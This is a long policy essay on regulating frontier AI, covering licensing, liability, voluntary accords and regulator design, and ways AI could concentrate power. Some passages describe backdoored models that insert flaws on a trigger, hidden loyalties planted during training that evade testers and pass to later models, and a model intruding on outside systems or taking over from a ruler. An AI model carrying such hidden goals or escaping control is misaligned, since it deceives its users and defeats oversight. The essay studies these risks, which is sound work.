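The strongest objection to a long ban is that it might become more dangerous the longer it lasts. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* examines a plan for a long international slowdown during which chips and unused research methods would pile up. A single project that secretly broke the rules could then use them all at once and might have superintelligence within a week. This is a worsening version of the leaking halt in the earlier worked example. Supporters of a ban could respond by limiting chip production too, which would require an agreement between states.

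Requiring a strict enough safety case would have almost the same effect as a ban. METR judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low mainly because they were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. If Westover is right, nobody will be able to write an honest safety case for a model that could cause one, so no such model should be approved.

The two policies differ most when reviewers cannot tell whether a model is safe, as happened with Astra. Amodei's second principle would require the government to find an unacceptable risk before blocking the model. The Statement on Superintelligence would require the developer of a superintelligent system to wait until most scientists agreed that it was safe.

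## Building a regulator that can keep up

Somebody outside the company has to judge the evidence, whether the burden of proof falls on the government or on the developer. No public body in the United States has both the knowledge and the legal power to do this. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose testers found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, works with companies by agreement and cannot forbid a release. Proposals for a stronger regulator differ mainly in how much it would have to know and how quickly it could change its rules.

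| Design | What the overseer has to know | How fast the rules can change |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Very little | Days, in either direction |
| Industry standards body | What its members know | Weeks or months, if members agree |
| Disclosure law | Whether companies published what they had to, and kept to it | Years for the law, days for the companies' own plans |
| Licensing by a public agency | Whether a particular system is safe enough | Often years, unless the law delegates the details |
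| Licensed private regulators | Whether those regulators get results | Months for methods, years for goals |
| Liability with insurance | What went wrong, after the harm | Case by case, over years |

### Promises

Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which later White House statements list as SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

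1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and sees that somebody fixes the problems.

The accord creates no common auditor or standard testing method, as Business Standard points out. Auditors assess whether a company's controls work as intended, so a company whose controls are intended to do little could pass easily. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

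On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The board committees have an even softer deadline, because companies "will aim" to have them meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

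Still, 65 days passed between the signing of the accord and the setting of dates, and Congress passed no frontier AI law in that time. Promises can also show legislators which measures are practical. The accord mentions that laws might follow, and Dario Amodei called it "a start". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that David Sacks, by contrast, treated it as the companies accepting responsibility. If Congress agrees with Sacks, the accord will have delayed legislation, although it was supposed to prepare for it.

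### An industry standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a more permanent arrangement, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They are modeling it on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with the other two companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

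FINRA writes rules, examines its members and can fine or expel them. It has this power because federal law requires almost every broker who deals with the public to join. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. The AI authority would have neither compulsory membership nor government oversight unless Congress provided them, and if membership were voluntary, a member that disliked a ruling could leave.

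李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* relays the fullest account of the plan, a report by the news site The Information. The authority would start at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would support outside testing before release, standardize incident reports, accredit auditors and spell out how companies should carry out their existing promises. Its planners had not decided whether it would test models itself.

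The White House had earlier drafted an order for a regulator run jointly with industry. The plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang opposed it, and officials told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. Meta and many developers of open-weight models are not expected to face evaluation in the first round. Some people in the industry fear that the authority's standards will shut out competitors who had no part in writing them. An industry body could easily fail to bind a large company that stays outside it while its strict standards burden a start-up that needs its approval to find customers.

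### Disclosure laws

A disclosure law requires companies to publish their safety plans and report accidents, but mostly lets them decide what the plans contain. California adopted one, SB 53, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill in 2024 that would have required safeguards before release and created a state board to oversee frontier models. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, as the lawyer Tam explains in *United States*.

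Legislators can write such a law without knowing how to make AI safe, and companies can revise their plans as the technology changes. But a company can comply by promising little, as critics say Anthropic does in its compliance framework. The penalties are also small. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, about what OpenAI took in every 40 minutes in 2025.

The European Union's AI Act requires more. Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have had to document their models and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses a systemic risk, and its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

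The European Commission's power to fine developers began a year later, on 2 August 2026, and models on the market before the duties started have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, or about $400 million for a company with OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's separate rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, by up to sixteen months because the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

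### Licences

Under a licensing system a company needs permission first, so officials have to judge each system and not just read about it. OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recalls. Two of the three main proposals in Congress would now let officials decide whether a model may be released. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

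| Proposal | Stage in early December 2026 | Who tests | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Introduced in July, since revised | Licensed independent organizations | Block dangerous models, but set no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Announced on 3 December | Independent organizations | Refuse approval, without which no advanced model could be released |
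| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block release and limit how fast capabilities grow |

None of these is law. Bills lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to start again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill through the House, but overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If Trump vetoed a bill, Democrats would need the votes of about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. The three proposals have one Republican sponsor between them, on the SAFE draft.

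Representative Pramila Jayapal would license AI companies as well as their models. Under her framework, which is not yet a bill, an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, renewed every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that executives would also certify their company's safety every quarter under penalty of perjury. Certification is a clever way to compensate for the regulator's ignorance because it puts the legal risk on the people who know most, but it helps less if nobody at the company understands the system either.

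China already has something close to licensing. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering many generative AI services to the public. The rules exempt systems that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so they could miss a powerful model used only internally. On 3 November 2026, the national economic planning agency announced faster AI legislation and safety standards covering a system's whole life cycle, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. These measures could close the gap if the life cycle begins with training. But the State Council, China's cabinet, included a general AI law in its legislative plans in both 2023 and 2024 and didn't produce one.

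The exemption is a weakness of any licence required only at release. A company can keep its best model unreleased, use it to build the next one, and never apply for a licence.

### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out another design in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would choose the outcome, such as a maximum rate of unauthorized intrusions by AI agents, and license several private regulators to achieve it. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators and follow its rules. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would revoke the licence of any that missed the target. Officials would then need to understand the results, while the regulators' staff, on private-sector salaries, kept up with the technology.

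The original FRONTIER Act adopted part of this approach. A new under secretary of commerce would license independent organizations to assess companies' practices and responses to risks, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). These organizations would be closer to auditors than to Hadfield and Clark's regulators, which would write their own rules.

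The danger is that companies will hire whoever is easiest on them. Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks that created mortgage securities also paid for the ratings. The American commission that investigated the crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

Better incentives might help regulators keep up. Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han modelled regulatory markets in 2023 and found that paying regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour works badly. AI companies adjust to how closely regulators are looking, which leaves regulators little reason to invent better tests. The researchers propose paying regulators by default and withholding payment only from those that miss something they should have caught.

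That requires the government to find out what the regulator missed, which is feasible for intrusions or data leaks. But catastrophes are too rare to judge a regulator by. A private regulator could supervise a company badly for ten years without one occurring, so for the worst risks the government would have to inspect the regulator's methods after all. It would then need much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

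### Liability and insurance

Under liability rules, companies decide how to prevent harm and pay for the harm they cause. Victims usually have to show that the developer was careless, which is hard when nobody knows why an agent did what it did. Hashim and colleagues write that the SAFE draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

The threat of having to pay damages deters a company only up to the point of bankruptcy. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% chance each year of causing $20 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $200 billion a year, but the owners can lose no more than the company, so their expected loss is $10 billion a year. They would turn down a $50 billion safety measure that removed the risk, even though society would gain $150 billion from it.

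Mowshowitz makes a similar distinction between damage OpenAI could easily pay for, some of which he would tolerate, and damage that has no limit. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages when a small harm could easily have been enormous. The Hugging Face attack looks like such a case, and a penalty based on the harm it might have caused would have given OpenAI a much stronger reason to prevent the next one.

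Compulsory insurance would give insurers a financial reason to inspect the machines they cover. In the nineteenth century, the Hartford Steam Boiler company inspected the boilers it insured, and boilers exploded often enough for it to learn which ones were dangerous. Insurers of superintelligence would have no similar record of accidents to learn from. Several American insurers asked state regulators in late 2025 for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies, which suggests they do not think they can price even the smaller risks of current AI yet.

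Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of an American nuclear reactor buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all the reactor owners share the excess, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Each owner therefore has a reason to want the others to run their plants carefully. A similar pool could give frontier AI developers the same incentive, though it would also need a cap, and the public would bear any loss above it.

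Courts can also act before harm occurs. In September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for an emergency order to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties had approved its safeguards. Some lawyers and commentators doubted that the order would survive a First Amendment challenge. If such an order succeeded, a judge with no technical staff would be setting policy for the whole industry based on the evidence the two sides chose to present.

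### The eighteen-month wait

Under the SAFE draft, the commerce secretary would be able to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, models will by then have gone through five doublings:

$$2^{18/3.6} = 2^5 = 32$$

The best public horizon would grow from 27 hours to 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. The table also gives results for other waits and for the older pace of one doubling every seven months.

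| Wait | Example | Horizon grows by, at 3.6 months | Horizon grows by, at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Rules under the AI Kill Switch Act | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 12 months | A law that starts a year after passage | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 18 months | Most of the SAFE draft | 32 times | 6 times |
| 30 months | The same, if Congress takes a year to pass it | About 320 times | About 20 times |

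All of these figures are extrapolations that assume a trend in tidy software tasks, which models complete in half of their attempts, will continue. Readers should not take the larger numbers literally. But even at the slower pace, legislators who pass the SAFE draft today would be writing rules for models that can do a month of work rather than three or four days.

Some delay is unavoidable, because an agency has to hire people and write standards. But a law could require companies to keep records, report incidents and admit inspectors from the day it passes, and delay only the duties that depend on new rules.

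### Drafting for systems nobody has seen

The AI Kill Switch Act shows how quickly a legal definition can fail to cover the cases it was written for. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems, but it covers only systems that companies offer to others and only incidents outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill might therefore not have applied to the attack that prompted it.

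Numerical limits also go out of date. The FRONTIER Act's July version defined a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third every year, then after two years a model as capable as one on today's threshold would need only a ninth as much and would fall outside the law. A revenue limit is no better. An earlier draft from June covered companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), so a laboratory that sold nothing would have been exempt.

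A rule that states an outcome lasts longer than one that prescribes a method. The rule "No system may gain access to an outside computer without its owner's permission" would have applied to the Hugging Face attack, and would still make sense for a model a thousand times as capable. Companies fairly complain that they can't tell from such rules how to comply. The regulator can publish a list of accepted methods, update it often, and let a company use another method if the company can show that it works as well. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models serves roughly this purpose.

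Somebody also needs the power to change the details without a new law. The European Commission can adjust the AI Act's computing threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object. In the United States, Congress has to grant such powers in plain words, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Even with those powers, writing a rule can be slow. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 16 federal rules it studied had taken about four years on average. A law on AI could let the regulator put a rule into effect at once and hear objections afterwards, provided the rule lapsed after, say, a year unless the regulator answered the objections and reissued it.

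The SAFE draft would let CAISI require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to stay within them. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Some legislators will find that too much power to give an agency. As a compromise, Congress could grant the power for two years, then decide whether to renew it based on how CAISI had used it.

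Emergency powers need an end date even more, because emergencies without one tend to last. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors kept renewing it for more than four decades. Under the original FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a company's development over an "imminent catastrophic risk". The word "imminent" protects companies from arbitrary orders, but if a dangerous model looks harmless until it acts, nobody will be able to prove in time that the risk is imminent. It might be better to set a lower standard of proof for a short order, perhaps 30 days, and require a higher one before a judge for any extension.

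Penalties should be large enough to matter in those 30 days. The Kill Switch bill would charge $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, which is only a little over half of OpenAI's average daily revenue in 2025.

### Federal law or state law

For three years, the June draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would have overridden state laws on how companies develop AI models. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that it would have overridden both the frontier safety laws and California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data.

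Supporters of the draft wanted one set of rules for a product that companies train once and sell everywhere. Otherwise, the strictest large state can set policy for people who never voted there. Brad Carson, whose group Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigned against the draft, objected in Roll Call (2026) that it made federal rules the maximum for state law instead of the minimum, even though states had acted while Congress stalled.

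Congress has moved towards Carson's view. The July bill narrowed the ban to cover only new state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. By late November, Trahan had proposed overriding only weaker state laws, and none of the three proposals from early December would override stronger state laws.

A floor is the safer choice while the technology is changing this fast. If a federal floor is badly designed, companies do some duplicate paperwork but states can fill the gaps, whereas only Congress can fix a badly designed ceiling. The worst arrangement would be a ceiling that took effect on signing while the federal duties started 18 months later, since there might be no rules at all in between.

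The argument for uniform rules is stronger for licences than for disclosure. A company can send the same incident report to three states, but it can't obey one state that requires a safeguard and another that forbids it. Congress could keep the floor for most duties and still let one federal body make the final decision on whether a frontier model may be released. Congress could also require every state to accept the same reporting form.

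### Staff, pay and computing

Enforcing any of these laws would require staff. The normal federal pay scale stops just under $200,000 a year, about half of what Anthropic advertises for entry-level jobs. Some people will accept less to do public work, especially if they worry about the technology, but an agency cannot rely on finding hundreds of them. In 1989 Congress freed several bank regulators from the normal scale so that they could compete for staff, and it could do the same for an AI regulator.

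Fees from the companies could pay for this, as they would for Jayapal's charter authority. But if six companies paid equal shares, each would provide about 17% of the budget, a larger share than Washington Mutual paid to the agency that failed to restrain it. Washington Mutual could also have switched regulators by changing its charter. The new regulator would be less likely to go easy on the companies that fund it if Congress set the fee by formula and no company could avoid it by choosing a different regulator.

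The field is also very small. 李 reports that candidates for scientific adviser to the planned standards authority included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, though the planners had not yet approached everyone on their list. A strict rule against conflicts of interest would exclude many of the people who understand the subject. Paying departing officials to wait a year before joining a company they supervised would cost little and reduce the temptation to please a future employer.

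Regulators need computers as well as people. Some of the authority's planners doubted that CAISI had the resources to test increasingly complex models. A law could require each developer to run the regulator's tests on its own machines and at its own expense, with an inspector present. The regulator would still want enough computing power to repeat a sample of the tests, because otherwise it could not tell whether the developer had run them on the right model.

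### The case against a strong regulator

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. This is called regulatory capture, and it can begin before a regulator exists. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it already was.

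Strict rules can unintentionally entrench large firms. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites after Europe's data protection law took effect in 2018. Within a week the sites were using 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors, and the market had become 17% more concentrated, largely in favour of Google and Facebook. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year but lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

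The FRONTIER Act's sponsors answer that their bill would spare smaller companies. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office stresses that the heavier duties depend on how much a company spends on AI research and development. In the July version, yearly audits applied only to developers that had spent at least $1 billion over three years. Basing duties on spending largely meets the objection about start-ups, but it leaves cheap, dangerous models to other laws. It also doesn't stop big companies from shaping the standards, which is a reason to pay universities, small developers and safety groups for their time helping to write them.

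Another objection is that a strong regulator would be designed around one forecast. An agency built to license a handful of giant models would be badly prepared if the main danger came from millions of small agents, and it would do needless harm if progress stalled. People who think AI is a normal technology would rather strengthen the agencies that already know medicine, finance or aviation. That is sensible for AI products in those fields, but none of those agencies would normally have reason to inspect a model that a company uses only for its own research. A new body could start with the power to gather information, which is useful under any forecast, and gain the power to refuse permission only when models met conditions that Congress had set in advance.

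Officials can also abuse a regulator, and existing proposals answer this objection least well. All three would put the regulator in the Commerce Department. Lau and colleagues report that the department's agents spent months investigating a large Nvidia customer for suspected chip smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. A spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the commerce secretary's family influenced his decisions. Whatever they find, the episode shows that the department has many connections to industry. A president could also use licences to reward loyal companies and punish critics.

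Governments would still have that power without a regulator, as the export controls on Anthropic's models in June showed. A licensing law could at least require officials to give written reasons and meet a deadline, and allow a quick appeal to a court. It could also confine the regulator to safety, so that officials could refuse a model because it hacks other systems but not because of the opinions it expresses. It would also help to have one body test the model and another decide whether to allow it. Publishing the test results before the decision would let anyone see whether the decision matched them.

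## How control of the machines becomes power over people

A president could use a licensing law to punish critics, but without such a law nobody may be able to stop the head of an AI company. Either situation could concentrate power, so that one person or a small group can decide for everyone else without an effective check. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call this concentration extreme when AI lets a few people disempower most others and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse the result. A very rich software company does not meet that definition as long as rivals can overtake it and courts can fine it.

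Researchers have described five ways that control of the machines could become power over people. Each relies on assumptions that may be false.

### Rulers who can do without helpers

David Hume wrote in 1741 that rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion". Dean Ball, who leads an OpenAI team that studies how free societies can adapt to AI, took up the point in 2026. He argues that autonomous weapons could replace soldiers and police, software could do most of officials' work, and taxes on data centres could replace taxes on wages. A ruler with all of these would no longer have to bargain with the public.

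The number of helpers matters a great deal. Suppose a coup fails if even one necessary participant refuses, and each has an independent 1% chance of refusing. The chance that all $n$ participants go along is

$$0.99^{\,n}.$$

If each participant in a coup independently has a 1% chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses is about 0.004% with a thousand participants and about 90% with ten. To reach 90% with a thousand people, each would have to be a hundred times less likely to refuse. These figures exaggerate the effect, because real coups survive some refusals and soldiers often wait to see which side is winning before they choose. But they show why a plotter would rather have fewer helpers than braver or greedier ones.

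A thousand copies of one AI model count as roughly one participant, because they will probably all make the same choice. A model that reliably refused illegal orders would be a better safeguard than most regiments, but anyone able to retrain it could remove that safeguard from every copy at once.

This mechanism would work only if the machines obeyed the ruler and needed few people to build, supply and repair them. It is still a projection, since every government today depends on human soldiers and officials.

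### Systems that only a few people may use

A developer might build a model far ahead of all others and keep it for itself. The model could do the work of an enormous staff, and the money it earned would pay for more computing power, which would extend the developer's lead. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, compares this to some companies becoming ten or a hundred times larger while the rest stay the same size. She told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview recorded in December 2025 that she mainly expects such organizations to use soft power, such as turning the public against their opponents or making deals with anyone who might obstruct them.

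Rich people can already hire large staffs, but they have to find workers with the right skills, persuade them and manage them. With capable AI, they could pay for more copies of the AI instead.

The mechanism works only if the lead is large and lasts long enough to use. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a four-month lead means a time horizon about 2.2 times as long. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, the same lead would mean a time horizon 16 times as long.

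Companies already have exclusive access to some models, including those Anthropic had trained but not released by October. Nobody is known to have used such access to gain control of a government.

### Hidden loyalties

A hidden loyalty is a disposition built into an AI system to serve one person or group without its other users knowing. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar described the danger in their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*. It would take four steps:

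1. Someone with access to a model's training plants the loyalty.
2. Testers fail to find it.
3. Ministries, armies and companies adopt the model because it is the best available.
4. The copies behave normally until they can act together, and those that help to train later models pass the loyalty on.

Experiments partly support the first two steps. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But a date is a much simpler trigger than the interests of a particular person.

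A model can also favour its owner without anyone planning it. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. xAI changed the model's instructions and said the model had inferred on its own that it should match the company's views. Users caught this because they could see the searches, but anyone who deliberately made a model loyal would design it to leave no such trace.

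The last step is a projection, but hiding a loyalty in a model does get easier as AI takes over research, because fewer employees see how the company trains each model. A head of state might not need secrecy. Hadshar describes a scenario in which one openly puts personally loyal AI into the armed forces and then cancels elections.

### Income that moves from workers to owners

Countries that depend on oil revenue often treat their citizens badly, partly because the government does not need them to be productive. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine expect AI to have a similar effect, which they call the "intelligence curse". If machines do most work more cheaply than people, income goes to the owners of computing power, and the state collects its taxes from them. The state then has less financial reason to educate people or keep them healthy.

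Suppose a state spends $100,000 on a child's education, and this raises the child's lifetime earnings by $500,000. At a tax rate of 30%, the treasury gets back $150,000. If competition from machines cuts the gain in earnings to $200,000, the treasury gets back only $60,000 and loses $40,000 per pupil. Parents could still vote for schools, but the treasury would no longer have a financial reason to build them.

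People in oil states can fare very differently. From 1995 to 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had the same autocrat throughout. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births to 9 in Oman, and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared the two countries, argue that autocrats share oil wealth when they fear a revolt. A ruler with a machine army would have less to fear, so people would be in a much weaker position if they lost their wages and their ability to rebel at the same time.

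Norway escaped the oil curse because it was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil, and its citizens could insist on a share.

The theory of the intelligence curse assumes that machines replace most workers instead of making them more productive. This has not happened so far, and workers' share of American output has stayed near 60% for over a century, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) note in *Gradual Disempowerment*. An early sign of the curse would be governments relying much more on company taxes, which supplied only 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022.

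### Losing influence with nobody planning it

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if nobody tried to take it. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people's work. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed people's work.

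The process could begin with ordinary competition. A company that insists on human managers loses to one that lets AI decide, and a state that relies on human analysts worries about falling behind its rivals. Young people stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which leaves employers with even less choice. Companies that profit from automation use some of the money to influence laws and public opinion in its favour. If AI also drafts and interprets the laws, citizens may need AI to find out what their rights are.

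In the milder version, people could be richer than ever and still hold elections, but they would decide very little. Growth might be fast and crime low, so the usual statistics would not show the problem. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring things like the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. In the worse version, machines would outbid people for land and energy until some people could not afford necessities.

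The mechanism depends on these pressures strengthening one another faster than people can push back. Some parts are familiar, such as companies lobbying for weaker rules, but the overall loss of control is a projection. Even if it had begun, it would be hard to say when.

### Three possible holders

Power could end up with a company chief, a head of state or the machines themselves. A measure that restrains one of them often strengthens another.

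| Holder | Likely route to power | Who can resist now | A remedy, and whom it strengthens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company chief | Sole access, hidden loyalties, income from computing | Boards, staff, cloud suppliers, governments | State control of the laboratories strengthens the head of state |
| Head of state | Loyal machines in the army and civil service | Courts, legislators, soldiers, companies that refuse | Company limits on military use strengthen company chiefs |
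| The machines | Gradual delegation, or goals that nobody intended | People who can still do the work and switch them off | Tight control by a few trusted people strengthens those people |

If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it protects people from the companies. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

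Spreading the technology as widely as possible has risks too. Ball warns against a world in which any malicious person could easily harm thousands or millions of others, and he also worries about AI that escapes human control altogether.

A would-be dictator who used machines to seize power would risk losing it to them. He would have to trust the machines with weapons and get rid of the officers and officials who might have noticed them misbehaving. If the machines had goals of their own, both steps would make it much easier for them to take over.

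### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a company chief and a head of state fought over who could set limits on an AI model. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million but would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted that it be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, the military had already put Claude on classified systems and reportedly used it in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

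On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, declared the company a supply chain risk, which required military contractors to cut commercial ties with it. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* notes that the government had historically reserved this label for foreign adversaries.

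Judge Rita Lin suspended these measures in March, and on 27 August she ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. The government had based the label on a belief that Anthropic kept secret access to its models after delivery, a fear close to that of hidden loyalties. It later dropped that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, as National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) reports. The concession is only partly reassuring, because nobody can fully inspect those other models either.

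On 25 September, an appeals court upheld a parallel ban under a different law, by two to one. The majority relied on two incidents. At one agency, Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Pentagon feared people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that its motives did not matter under this law, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

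Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

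The rulers Hume described were limited by people who could refuse to obey. The Pentagon treated a machine's ability to refuse as a defect, and two of the three judges found its concern reasonable. The concern has merit because commanders cannot plan around a system that may stop working, and voters never chose Dario Amodei to decide what their army may do. But if every supplier gives up its limits on what its machines will do, a government that wanted to watch its whole population would need far fewer people to agree.

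The dispute also showed that neither side could easily crush the other. Anthropic says it lost billions of dollars in business, yet in November it raised $81.3 billion on the stock market, more than any company before it.

### Computing, revenue and elections

AI depends on several industries, some far more concentrated than others. Stead and Hobbs give figures for chips, and Epoch AI gives estimates for computing power.

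| What | Who | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of AI chips by value, early 2026 | Nvidia | 83% |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | TSMC, in Taiwan | About 90% |
| Ownership of AI computing power, end of 2025 | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 71%, up from 63% in early 2024 |
| Use of AI computing power, end of 2025 | OpenAI | 10–15% |
| Use of AI computing power, end of 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta's laboratories | Probably under half |

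Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so their chiefs, unlike Google's, depend on suppliers who could cut them off. Both companies reportedly want to own more of their computers, which would remove one of the few outside checks on them. Epoch AI also thinks the leading developers may use a much larger share of the world's computing power within a few years.

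Revenue is concentrated too. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earned together. But revenue is a poor measure of influence, because people can rely on a free model for news and advice, and anyone can run an open-weight model without paying its developer.

AI companies and their backers also spent heavily on the November 2026 midterm elections. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* compares two rival networks. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Public First, which wants stricter rules and gets some of its money from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won.

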